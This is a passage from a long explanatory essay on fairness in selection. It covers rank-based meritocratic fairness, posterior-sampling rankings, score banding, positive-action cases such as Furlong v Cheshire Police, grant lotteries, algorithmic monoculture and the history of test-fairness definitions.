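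Their solution is to define merit as true rank within one's own population. If 98% of all game theorists have lower scores than Maya, her rank is 0.98, and she has more merit than Leo, an economic historian whose rank is 0.95. The department doesn't know these ranks, because it sees only the people who applied this year. Maya may be third among this year's game theorists and Leo first among the economic historians just because more strong game theorists than usual applied and fewer strong historians did.

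"Never favour a less qualified applicant" can then mean three things, depending on when we compare Maya's chances with Leo's. Ex-ante fairness compares them before anyone knows who else will apply. Ex-interim fairness compares them after all the applications are in but before the department makes its draw. Ex-post fairness applies to the result, so the department may hire Leo only if it also hires Maya. An applicant who knows nothing about her competitors should be satisfied with ex-ante fairness. One who has seen the whole pool could still object to it, and would want at least ex-interim fairness.

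Kearns and colleagues calculated the regret of each version, which is how far the average true rank of the people selected falls short of the best achievable average. In the table, n is the number of applicants and s the number of places, and the figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| Version | Requirement | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | Maya's chance is at least Leo's, averaged over who else might apply | 1/n, if all populations send equally many applicants |
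| Ex-interim, exact | Maya's chance is at least Leo's, given the actual applicants | Does not shrink as n grows |
| Ex-interim, approximate | Leo's chance is at most e^ε times Maya's, given the actual applicants | √s/n, if the populations send similar numbers |
| Ex-post | Leo gets a place only if Maya does | Impossible to guarantee |

Ex-post fairness is impossible to guarantee because the department would have to identify the truly best people from a sample. Ex-ante fairness is easy when the subfields send the same number of applicants, since the department can take those who rank highest among this year's applicants from their own subfield. The same method can fail when the numbers are unequal. If ten historians and 100 game theorists apply for five posts, the best historian is in the top 10% of her pool, but five game theorists are in the top 5% of theirs, so all five posts go to game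 theorists even if the historian is the best in the world.

### Why exact ex-interim fairness leads to a lottery

Exact ex-interim fairness fails because of chains. Suppose scores in each subfield follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the department doesn't know either average. With 100 applicants from each subfield, it can estimate each average to within about 0.1. Suppose also that a game theorist is 0.25 above her subfield's estimated average and a historian is 0.35 above his. He looks better, but the chance that her true rank is higher is roughly one in four. So the department can't give him a higher chance of selection without a serious risk of breaking the rule.

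By the same reasoning, the historian at 0.35 must have the same chance as a second game theorist at 0.45. The two game theorists must then have equal chances, even though the department knows that the second is better, since they are on the same scale. The chain continues in steps of 0.1 in both directions for as long as each step contains somebody from each subfield. With bell curves, it covers most applicants. Kearns and colleagues proved that for some pairs of populations, a department that wants to be nearly certain of following the rule has to choose almost uniformly at random, at least when the number of places grows faster than the square root of the number of applicants. More applicants make the estimates more precise, which makes the steps smaller, but they also fill in those smaller steps, so the chain doesn't break.

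### Adding noise to the ranking

The approximate version avoids this by letting a less qualified applicant have a slightly higher chance. With ε = 0.1, Leo's chance may be at most 1.11 times Maya's, and with ε = 1, at most 2.7 times. The algorithm that achieves this, called FairTop, has three steps:

1. For each applicant, it calculates the share of applicants from the same population who did at least as well. The best of 100 gets 0.01.
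2. It divides this share by its margin of error, so that one point on the new scale is roughly the amount by which chance could mislead the department.
3. It adds a random number to each result and selects the s applicants with the lowest totals.

The third step, NoisyTop, is adapted from differential privacy, a field that uses random noise to protect personal data. If two applicants' results differ by one point, their chances of selection differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With high probability, a truly better applicant falls no more than one point behind a worse one through bad luck, so the worse one's advantage stays within the permitted factor. A small ε requires a lot of noise, which brings the selection closer to a lottery.

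The second step makes the method more efficient because the margin of error is much smaller near the top of a population than in the middle. Somebody who comes first out of 100 is very probably among the best few per cent of the population, while the fiftieth person's rank in the population is less certain. Without this step, the department would have to add as much noise at the top as in the middle.

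In one simulation, 100 people from one population and 50 from another applied for 15 places. With ε = 10, the guarantee was useless, because it allowed a less qualified applicant up to 22,000 times the chance of a better one. The worst ratio that actually occurred was only 1.56. But the regret was about 0.20, which means that the people selected averaged around the 75th percentile of their populations, compared with about the 95th for the best 15 and the 50th for a plain lottery.

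Taking the highest-ranked applicants had much lower regret, but it missed at least one of the true top 15 in about 87% of trials, so a less qualified applicant was certain to be chosen over that person. Estimating each population's average and assuming bell curves went wrong in about 53% of trials. If one population's scores are instead spread evenly over a wide range, this method selects almost nobody from the other. FairTop avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

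An institution that can be flexible about how many people it accepts can instead set a separate, slightly random cut-off for each population and accept everyone above it. Nobody loses to a less qualified applicant from the same population, and the comparison between populations is still approximately fair. The number accepted will vary, by roughly ten either way for 100 places, which a university could manage but a department with three posts could not. Institutions that select every year can also keep old applications for comparison, which makes the ranks more accurate over time.

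### When rank within a group measures merit

Ranking people within groups is easiest to defend when the groups are equally good and only the scales differ. If game theorists and historians are equally able but historians cite each other less, ranking within each field removes a difference in citation counts that is unrelated to merit. The department can't tell from the scores whether the groups are equally good, so it needs some other reason to believe they are.

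The argument is different for singers, footballers and mathematicians, the example in the paper's summary. Nobody can say whether singers are as good as mathematicians. A school that wants excellence in each field can reasonably treat the best 1% of each as equals, but that is a decision about what the school values. Treating them as equals also ignores that the top 1% may be harder to reach in a field that attracts more talented people.

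Ranking applicants within their own group is most controversial when it is meant to make up for unequal opportunities. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, apply it to ethnic groups, some of which may have lower rewards because of discrimination or because they had less money to acquire skills. Comparing people only within their group then shows how well they did with similar opportunities, which is close to how the economist John Roemer measures effort.

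But effort isn't the same as merit if merit means how well somebody would do the job. Suppose graduates of a poorly funded nursing school have success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and graduates of a rich one have rates between 0.6 and 0.8. If we rank graduates within their own schools, the best graduate of the poor school outranks nearly everyone from the rich school, although the rich school's graduates would all do the job better. Hiring by rank therefore breaks the order condition if merit means expected performance. It corrects an error if the low rates come from biased managers. But if they come from worse training, it gives patients less capable nurses, and a hospital would need a reason other than merit to accept that.

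The two approaches also produce very different workforces. If one applicant from each of K groups applies in each round, independently of the others, ranking within groups gives each group's applicant a 1/K chance of being selected, because everyone's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An employer that maximises performance would never hire from the poorer nursing school. Grazzi and colleagues show that when two groups differ, the best rule by one standard can keep losing by the other in every round, however long the employer learns.

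They tested a learning version of the rank rule on US census data, with ten people at a time from the six largest ethnic groups. The reward was an estimate of income. Two ordinary methods selected smaller shares of four of the groups. The rank rule selected about the same share of each, and its choices still had higher estimated incomes than random ones. This shows that the method can learn ranks from real data. But discrimination affects income, so the experiment can't show whether rank or income is the better measure of merit. American employers couldn't use the method on employment test scores by race or sex, because adjusting scores that way has been banned since 1991.

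The choice of comparison group can also distort the ranks. Kearns and colleagues assume that applicants are random draws from their populations. If an engineering firm's reputation puts off all but the strongest women, a woman who ranks in the middle of the female applicants may be far above the middle of all female engineers, and the firm would underrate her. Narrower groups contain more similar people, but fewer of them. If a department divides 200 applicants among 20 subfields, each has ten on average, and the best of ten has about a 6% chance of falling outside the top quarter of the subfield as a whole.

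## Uncertain merit, near-ties and lotteries

Two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The grades are weak evidence that the first is better, so an employer who knows nothing else can't tell whether she has more merit. Always choosing her gives her the job for a slight edge in the odds, while tossing a coin ignores that edge. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) propose a middle course as an axiom. If A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, a fair procedure must treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. If there is a 60% chance that the applicant with the 3.9 is better, she should come out ahead 60% of the time. When the employer knows everyone's merit, the axiom reduces to the ordering demand that an applicant who is at least as good as another be treated at least as well.

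### Drawing a ranking from the evidence

To apply the axiom, an employer needs a posterior distribution, which says how probable each combination of merits is, given the evidence about the applicants. A ranking procedure is φ-fair if, for every applicant x and every number k,

P(x is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ · P(x is among the k best).

The probability on the left comes from the procedure's randomization, and the one on the right comes from the posterior. A φ of 1 means full fairness, and a φ of 0 lets the employer rank people in any order.

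A simple way for the employer to be fully fair is to draw one set of merits at random from the posterior and rank the applicants by those merits. An applicant with a 20% probability of being the best then comes first in 20% of draws. Computer scientists call this procedure posterior sampling or Thompson sampling.

Singh and colleagues give an example with three applicants, which we can read as a competition for two equally good posts. Applicant A certainly has merit 1, while B and C each have an even chance of merit 1 or merit 0. If ties are broken at random, the probabilities are as follows.

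| Applicant | Probability of being the best | Probability of being among the best two | Chance of a post if the firm maximises merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| B | 21% | 54% | 50% |
| C | 21% | 54% | 50% |

A firm that maximizes expected merit always hires A, plus either B or C, for an expected total of 1.5. Posterior sampling instead gives the applicants the chances in the middle column. It leaves A out one time in twelve, when all three drawn merits are 1 and A loses the tie. This lowers the expected total by 3%, to about 1.46.

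Here the firm can avoid even that loss by accepting slightly less than full fairness. If it always hires A, B's chance is 50% instead of 54%, which is 92% of what full fairness requires. So with φ = 0.92 the firm can still expect 1.5, provided it also puts each name first often enough. It could more crudely use posterior sampling 92% of the time and the merit-maximising ranking otherwise, but this loses some merit for the same guarantee. Singh and colleagues use a linear program to find the φ-fair ranking with the highest expected merit, which is practical for several hundred applicants.

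Full fairness can also greatly reduce the expected merit of the person selected. In another of their examples, a job portal recommends one person. It knows that one majority candidate has merit 1, and that one minority candidate is slightly better and the other minority candidates have merit 0, but it doesn't know which minority candidate is the better one. Suppose there are ten minority candidates and the best has merit 1.1. Full fairness gives each of them a one-in-ten chance and the majority candidate none, because he is certainly not the best, even though he has a 90% chance of being better than any particular minority candidate. The expected merit of the recommendation is then 0.11, compared with 1 if the portal recommended him.

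Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the portal a strong reason to find out which minority candidate is the good one. They show this only for the example and leave open whether fairness always makes information more valuable to the selector. An employer who has to fill the post tomorrow can't act on this incentive and would probably hire badly.

Like the distance between applicants, the posterior contains moral judgements. An admissions officer may think that tutors raise wealthy applicants' test scores without raising their potential. Singh and colleagues want the officer to express this belief in the posterior, where others can dispute it, instead of subtracting points. But if the posterior is biased against a group, the ranking will be too.

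### The KDD experiment

Singh and colleagues tested posterior sampling at KDD 2020, an online data-mining conference, using a system that recommended the conference's papers to participants. One group saw papers in order of a relevance score, which depended mostly on how closely a paper's words matched the participant's own work. For the other group, the system drew each paper's relevance from a bell curve around its score and ranked the papers by the draws. Of the 923 people who signed up, 213 used the system with the fixed ranking and 248 used it with the random one.

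| Average per user | Ranking by score | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Papers bookmarked | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Posterior sampling roughly halved the number of papers that hardly anyone saw. The Gini coefficient of exposure, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.330 to 0.300. Users with the random ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much. But the experiment was too small to show whether the drops in reading and saving were due to chance. Mistakes also do little harm in this setting, because people can scroll past a dull paper.

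The result from film ratings was clearer. Ranking 40 films by posterior sampling lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most two points under the most extreme settings tested. But a small average loss over long lists is little evidence of the effect on a firm with one vacancy, as the job portal shows.

### Rare high achievers

φ-fairness considers only who is better, not by how much. Suppose a funding agency can support one of two researchers. A will certainly produce work of merit 1. B has a 1% chance of producing work of merit 1,000, and otherwise produces nothing. B's expected merit is 10, ten times A's, but a fully fair agency can't choose B more than 1% of the time. Many agencies say they want exactly this kind of high-risk research.

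Singh and colleagues reply that the agency has defined merit badly. If it cares about breakthroughs, it shouldn't measure merit by the number of citations. It could instead use the probability of more than 100,000 citations, and then B has more merit and may get the grant every time.

Treating merit as a probability works for the agency, but it also lets employers avoid the axiom's constraint. An employer can define merit as expected performance given the CV. The employer then knows every applicant's merit exactly, and ranking by score counts as perfectly fair under the axiom. The axiom only constrains selectors who accept that merit is how someone would actually perform in the job, whatever the evidence predicts.

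### Score bands

Some employers handle near-ties more simply, by treating scores as equal when the gap between them could easily be measurement error. Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed this method, called banding, in 1991. *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection* (Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg, 1998) describes it as a way to keep useful tests while reducing adverse impact. Within a band, the employer can choose on other grounds, such as workforce diversity.

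The width of a band is

C × SD × √(1 − reliability) × √2.

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error, and C sets the level of confidence (1.96 for 95% confidence). For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the typical error in one score is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. A gap between two scores contains both people's errors, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or about 4.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a band of about 8.8 points. If the best applicant scores 95, everyone who scores at least 86.2 counts as equal to her.

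But unlike equality, being indistinguishable doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a test can't distinguish applicants 7 points apart but can distinguish those 14 points apart. If Priya scores 95, Tom 88 and Ewa 81, the test can't distinguish Tom from either of the others, but it can distinguish Priya from Ewa. An employer who gave equal chances to every indistinguishable pair would have to give all three the same chance, and then extend it to lower scorers in the same way, as with the chained intervals. Measuring the band only from the top score prevents this, but it excludes Ewa while including Tom, even though the test can't distinguish them.

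Banding treats scores 8 points apart as equal if they fall in the same band, but treats a 1-point gap as meaningful if it crosses the band's edge. The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that this inconsistency makes all banding "fatally flawed logically". *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that the inconsistency is real but denies that it is fatal, because many other measurement and decision systems in the behavioural sciences share it. Any pass mark, for example, separates applicants who score one point apart on either side of it but treats everyone who passes as equal.

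How often the higher scorer is better depends on whether "better" means having more of the trait that the test measures or doing better work. The table below assumes bell curves and a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and job performance, which Aguinis and colleagues put at the top of the typical range.

| Gap in test scores | Chance that the higher scorer has more of the trait | Chance that the higher scorer would do the job better | Same band? |
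|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58% | 52% | Yes |
| 7 points | 93% | 61% | Yes |
| 14 points | Over 99% | 72% | No |

The band is too generous for comparing people on the trait the test measures, because it treats Priya and Tom as equals although she almost certainly has more of it. But it looks rather strict for predicting job performance, since Ewa is outside the band and would still do better work than Priya more than one time in four. Critics of banding can point out that small advantages add up. An employer who always took the higher scorer of two people 7 points apart would gain about a third of a standard deviation in performance per hire, on average.

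Aguinis and colleagues calculate the band on job performance and translate it back into test scores. In their example, applicants who score 4.19 or more out of 5 in a structured interview count as equal. But weak tests and unreliable performance ratings make the bands very wide. With a correlation of 0.2 between test scores and performance, and a reliability of 0.6 for the ratings, the band on a five-point test is 4.47 points wide, so it includes everybody.

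Ordinary bands also widen as tests become less reliable. At a reliability of 0.7, the 8.8-point band grows to about 15 points. According to *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, a band will probably include a large share of the applicants when reliability is moderate or low. This gives an employer who wants more discretion in choosing among applicants a reason to prefer a less reliable test.

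Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) argue that the usual calculation of measurement error in score banding is incorrect. Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001) answered ten questions about banding in *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*, presenting the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers separately.

### Tie-breaks in favour of an under-represented group

European courts have had to decide how nearly equal two candidates must be before an employer may prefer one because of sex. Bremen automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts at that level. In Kalanke (1995), the European Court of Justice ruled that giving women this absolute and unconditional priority was unlawful. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a North Rhine-Westphalia rule that also applied only between equally qualified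 candidates, because that rule let reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance in his favour.

In Abrahamsson (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one, as long as the difference wasn't too great. It did allow a preference for the under-represented sex between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", after an objective assessment that considered every candidate's personal situation. The word "substantially" matters because two candidates are hardly ever exactly equal. Advocate General Saggio, who advised the court, had called a requirement of absolute equality a fiction.

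Britain has a similar rule in section 159 of the Equality Act 2010. An employer may, but need not, prefer an applicant because of a protected characteristic if it reasonably thinks that people who share the characteristic are disadvantaged or under-represented. The applicant must be "as qualified as" the rival, the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be a proportionate way of reducing the disadvantage or raising participation.

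### The Cheshire Police case

In 2017, 675 people applied to become constables in Cheshire. The force interviewed 182 of them, passed 127 and declared all 127 equal. It offered places first to women and to ethnic minority, LGBT and disabled candidates, then to people who spoke English as a second language, and then to people who already worked for the force. It filled the remaining places by scores from an earlier assessment centre. A white heterosexual man who was among the 127 but did not get a place sued the force.

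An employment tribunal in Liverpool ruled for Furlong in *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*. It agreed that the force had reasonably thought women and ethnic minority and LGBT officers were under-represented, but it did not believe that 127 people could be equally suitable. The notes showed large differences between candidates. The interviewers had given one 27 points out of 33, called another a "weak pass" and written of a third that she was not ready for the role. And the force had gone back to the assessment scores, which would make no sense if everybody were equal. The tribunal also found that the force had a policy of favouring certain groups, which section 159 forbids.

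A paralegal at Furlong's solicitors turned the interview notes into marks and calculated that the force could have filled 56 of 85 places before reaching him. The tribunal thought her method might not be completely reliable, but found that he would probably have got a place if the force had used its notes.

The tribunal relied on common sense about large pools and didn't examine how accurate the interview marks were. A good interview on one day is weak evidence, and some of the differences in the notes were probably noise. But the force had not claimed that its interviews were too unreliable to separate people. It had ignored what its interviewers recorded. In guidance the tribunal quotes, the College of Policing asks how narrow a score band must be for everyone in it to count as equal, and says only that there is some flexibility. Under government guidance, which is firmer, scores of 71%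 and 91% against a pass mark of 70% generally do not show equal merit.

The decision doesn't bind other courts because it is not an appeal ruling, according to At Work Partnership's *Positive action*. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process* reports that a later tribunal also ruled against Thames Valley Police, which had given a minority ethnic sergeant a detective inspector's post without letting three white officers apply. An employer that doesn't compare candidates can hardly show that the person it chose was as qualified as the others.

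### Broome's argument from claims

An employer who doesn't want to break ties by group membership can draw lots. The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known argument for this. He holds that when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. He extends this to nearly equal claims because he thinks it would be odd if someone with a slightly weaker claim had to have no chance, so chances should be proportional to claims. If merit gives people a claim to a job, their chances of getting it should be proportional to their merit.

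Broome would hold his lottery even if the employer knew everyone's merit exactly, whereas posterior sampling uses chance only because the employer doesn't know who is better. His lottery respects the ordering demand but violates formal equality of opportunity.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that Broome gives no argument for the extension to unequal claims and only reports that he finds it plausible. They suggest that fairness may just require giving the good to those with the strongest claims. For jobs, this objection seems right to the extent that the employer knows who is better. A hospital that knows one surgeon is better than another would need a strong reason to choose between them by lottery, since patients would be worse off with the weaker surgeon. If the hospital has only a noisy score, it doesn't know whose claim is strongest. It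 could still pick whoever is most likely to be better, but it couldn't tell the loser that her claim was weaker.

Lotteries also have to be believable. Singh and colleagues point out that when an employer makes a decision only once, it is hard or impossible to check that it really drew lots. A public draw would solve this. A coin toss is fair only before the coin lands, but they think it is still fairer than choosing an applicant with a 3.91 over one with a 3.90, because that choice is also close to random and is just easier to defend. Some philosophers would hold a lottery among everyone who is good enough, but mainly because people had unequal chances to become the best.

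### Partial lotteries without jumps

Several research funders use lotteries, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy. Most fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among those in the middle. One motive is to spare reviewers long arguments about proposals that are almost equally good.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) show in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that this design brings back the problem it was meant to solve. In their example, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal gets one, and the next two have an even chance of the other. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by one point, it joins the lottery and its chance rises from zero to one third. The second and third proposals' chances fall from one half to one third, although their scores are unchanged.

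Goldberg and colleagues require a lottery to be smooth, which means that when one review changes by some amount, the changes in everyone's chances add up to at most a fixed multiple of that amount. They achieve this with the Clipped Linear Lottery. If uᵢ is a proposal's score on a scale from 0 to 1, its chance is

pᵢ = w·uᵢ + b,

except that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The funder chooses the slope w, and b is whatever number makes the chances add up to the number of grants. In one of their examples, four proposals compete for two grants, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. Proposals with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 then have chances of 20% and 80%. The weakest proposal has no chance, and the strongest is certain of a grant. If each score is the average of four reviews, a reviewer who changes a mark by 0.1 can change that proposal's chance by at most five percentage points.

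A flatter slope makes the lottery smoother but selects weaker proposals. Goldberg and colleagues proved that hardly any smooth rule can do much better than theirs in the worst case. If a funder awards one grant for every ten proposals and scores each proposal by its average review, the best possible smooth rule could reduce the worst-case regret by at most a tenth, unless the funder wants a proposal's chance of funding to be even less sensitive to reviews than its average score is. The clipped rule also gives the highest value of any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on a given set of scores.

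They tested two existing lotteries on real reviews from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, by simulating the choice of which accepted papers to present as talks. Both lotteries, one from the Swiss foundation and one from their own earlier work, give each paper a range of plausible scores. Under either lottery, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. The clipped rule was much less sensitive to such changes for the same loss of quality.

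Like the Lipschitz condition, smoothness can rule out simply picking the best proposals, even when the funder is sure which ones are better. The clipped rule also doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are. A funder with ten careful reviews per proposal and one with two hasty reviews could choose the same slope and give the same chances, although the first has much better evidence. A funder who wants the chances to reflect the evidence would have to take the reliability of the reviews into account when setting the slope.

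### When many employers use one algorithm

If every employer buys the same screening software, an applicant it underrates has no other employer to try. The writer Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan discuss several versions of this objection to shared algorithms, including one by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who wants individual firms to add randomness to their screening.

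Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Whether or not the firms share a ranking, one candidate is left without a job, and if we know nothing about the rankings, each candidate's risk is one in three. If the firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. If they use separate rankings, someone who comes second in both can be left without a job, because each firm prefers a different person.

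Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm makes everyone's chance of a job either 0 or 1, while fairness requires chances in between that reflect merit. Hedden and Raghavan answer that even if this ideal is right, intermediate chances don't necessarily bring a system closer to it. Suppose that two people's ideal chances are 90% and 10%. A system that gives them 100% and 0% is closer to the ideal than one that gives each of them 50%. To prefer separate algorithms on this ground, one would have to show that they get the chances roughly right.

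These arguments seem sound for the average applicant but don't help Behm much. The one-in-three risk is based on the assumption that we know nothing about the algorithm, whereas he had good reason to think that this one counted something irrelevant against him. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, so the same people won't lose out every year, but a health condition may never change. Their best reply to him is probably that a bias is easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in ninety separate ones.

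They take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring in more information. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates applied to firms that saw only noisy estimates of their merit. Firms with independent estimates hired better people overall than firms that shared one estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best, but in practice someone would have to collect and pay for all that information. Separate algorithms also lose much of their advantage if they make similar mistakes, which is likely when they learn from overlapping data.

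A shared algorithm may also learn too little about people it once underrated. If a hiring platform always shows recruiters the candidates who look best so far, someone with an unlucky start may never get the chance to show their ability. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with two options of unknown quality and 1,000 choices. When everyone shared the same information and picked whichever option looked better, they ended up favoring the wrong one more often than separate groups did. A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately trying uncertain candidates, as UCB does. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that recruiters would accept such an algorithm, because each wants the best candidate now and would be giving that up for information that mostly helps others.

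## Equal scores and equal performance

An employer that wants to treat equally qualified applicants alike has to decide whether "equally qualified" means having the same score or being likely to do the job equally well. Because scores contain errors, a rule can treat people with equal scores alike and still give equally good workers unequal chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" fits both readings, so it doesn't determine which one fairness requires.

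### One test score, two predictions

Suppose a firm tests its applicants, and each test score is the applicant's merit plus a random error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. High scorers have had good luck on average, so the best prediction of their merit is a little closer to the mean than their score. If the applicants come from two groups with different means, each prediction moves towards the mean of the applicant's own group:

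predicted merit = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × test score.

Reliability is again the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) attributes this estimate to the psychologist Truman Kelley. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) uses it to model how employers judge applicants.

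Nora belongs to a group with a mean of 50 and Lena to a group with a mean of 40. Both score 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. The firm's predictions are

Nora: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = 58

Lena: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56.

The prediction for Lena is lower because a merit of 60 is rarer in her group, so a larger share of the people in that group who score 60 did so by luck.

Take two other applicants, one from each group, who both have a true merit of 60. The test is unbiased, so each will score 60 on average. From a score of 60, the firm will predict a merit of 58 for the applicant from Nora's group and 56 for the one from Lena's. Suppose the firm hires everybody with a predicted merit of at least 57, and that merit in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. Applicants from Nora's group then need a test score of 58.75, and those from Lena's need 61.25. Among applicants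 whose true merit is 60, 62% of Nora's group and 38% of Lena's get the job.

| Pair, with one applicant from each group | If the firm ranks by test score | If the firm ranks by predicted merit |
|---|---|---|
| Both scored 60 on the test | Alike | Favours Nora's group |
| Both have a predicted merit of 58 (test scores of 60 and 62.5) | Favours Lena's group | Alike |
| Both would perform at 60 | Alike | Favours Nora's group |

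If a firm uses predicted merit as its score, people with equal scores perform equally well on average, but equally good workers get unequal chances. If it uses the raw test score, equally good workers get equal chances, but Nora can complain that people with her score do better work than people with Lena's. No rule treats all three pairs alike unless the test is perfect or the group means are equal.

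### Statistical discrimination

Economists call it statistical discrimination when employers use group averages to make up for poor evidence about individuals. Edmund Phelps described it in his 1972 article "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism". *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that Gary Becker's older theory assumes employers care directly about the identity of the people they hire. In Phelps's theory they care only about output, so a firm could mark Lena down without disliking her group.

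Whether this wrongs Lena is disputed. Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model shows economic discrimination between groups, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argue that if the firm ignored group membership, it would discriminate against Nora's group, whose members do better work at the same test score. They concede that a worker from the lower-scoring group will on average earn less than an equally able worker from the other group. But they mostly trace the injustice to what happened before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

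A common objection is that employers should judge Lena by her own characteristics. In 1975 the economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people by their group's averages rather than their own characteristics. Aigner and Cain ask whether a test score is an "own" characteristic, since it also places someone in the group of people with that score. Any prediction relies on generalisations, as Binns noted, but some may be worse than others. Lena earned her 60 and could retake the test, but she can't change her group's mean. If every firm adjusts for that mean, she loses two points wherever she applies.

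Philosophers disagree too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden thinks that a fair score must carry the same evidence for every group, since otherwise it treats people differently because of their group. But with this test, the firm can meet that requirement only by giving Lena a lower score because of her group. Hu objects that if an imperfect score means the same for one pair of groups, it will mean something different for some other grouping of the same people. Schauer argues that fairness sometimes requires us to ignore real differences, as airports do when they screen everyone's bags even though some travellers pose more risk.

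The firm's excuse is weakest when it could easily get better evidence. A test with a reliability of 0.95 would shrink the gap between Nora and Lena from 2 points to 0.5 points.

### The test-fairness debate

Psychologists argued about these two readings long before computer scientists did. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which raised doubts about the fairness of employment and admissions tests. In 1966 Robert Guion wrote that discrimination is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on a job have unequal probabilities of being hired for it. He recognised that nobody can observe a probability of success, so an employer needs a model to estimate it.

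T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1968. By her definition, a test is biased against a group if a single prediction formula for everyone consistently predicts too low for that group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. For Nora and Lena, a single formula would predict the same merit, somewhere between 56 and 58, which is too low for Nora and too high for Lena. The test is therefore biased against Nora's group by Cleary's definition, even though that group has the higher mean.

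Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an employer uses a test. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would succeed, a firm that hires 25 from A should hire 15 from B. This can require a different cut-off for each group. Thorndike accepted that his definition would always conflict with a definition based on individual predictions.

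Richard Darlington showed the same year how much the definitions differed by expressing each as the correlation it allows between group membership and test scores. In the table, r(G,P) is the correlation between group and performance, and r(S,P) is the correlation between score and performance. The last column assumes r(G,P) = 0.2 and r(S,P) = 0.5.

| Definition | Correlation allowed between group and score | Example |
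|---|---|---|
| Cleary: equal scores predict equal performance | r(G,P) / r(S,P) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: selection in proportion to success | r(G,P) | 0.2 |
| Equal performers get equal scores on average | r(G,P) × r(S,P) | 0.1 |
| Scores don't differ by group | 0 | 0 |

Hutchinson and Mitchell note these translations are exact only for bell curves. The first three definitions agree only if the test is perfect or performance doesn't differ by group. The weaker the test, the more they differ. Cleary's definition allows a larger difference in scores between groups, while the rule that equal performers should get equal scores allows a smaller one. The raw test that Nora and Lena took satisfies the rule about equal performers but fails Cleary's definition. Darlington thought the choice was a matter of policy and wanted institutions to state openly how they would balance accuracy against cultural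 factors.

In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Robert Linn described the converse, in which the same share of those selected from each group would succeed, but he did not recommend it. By the end of the decade the debate had largely died out, partly because nobody could say which definition to prefer. The question was still unsettled in 1981, when the United States Employment Service began, with no public debate, to rank applicants within their own ethnic group. Congress banned the method in 1991.

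### Equal true positive rates

Computer scientists later arrived at Cole's definition on their own. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require that

P(selected | would succeed, group A) = P(selected | would succeed, group B).

The probability on each side is the group's true positive rate. Suppose again that 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would succeed. If the firm hires 40 of the 50, it must hire 24 of the 30 so that both rates are 80%.

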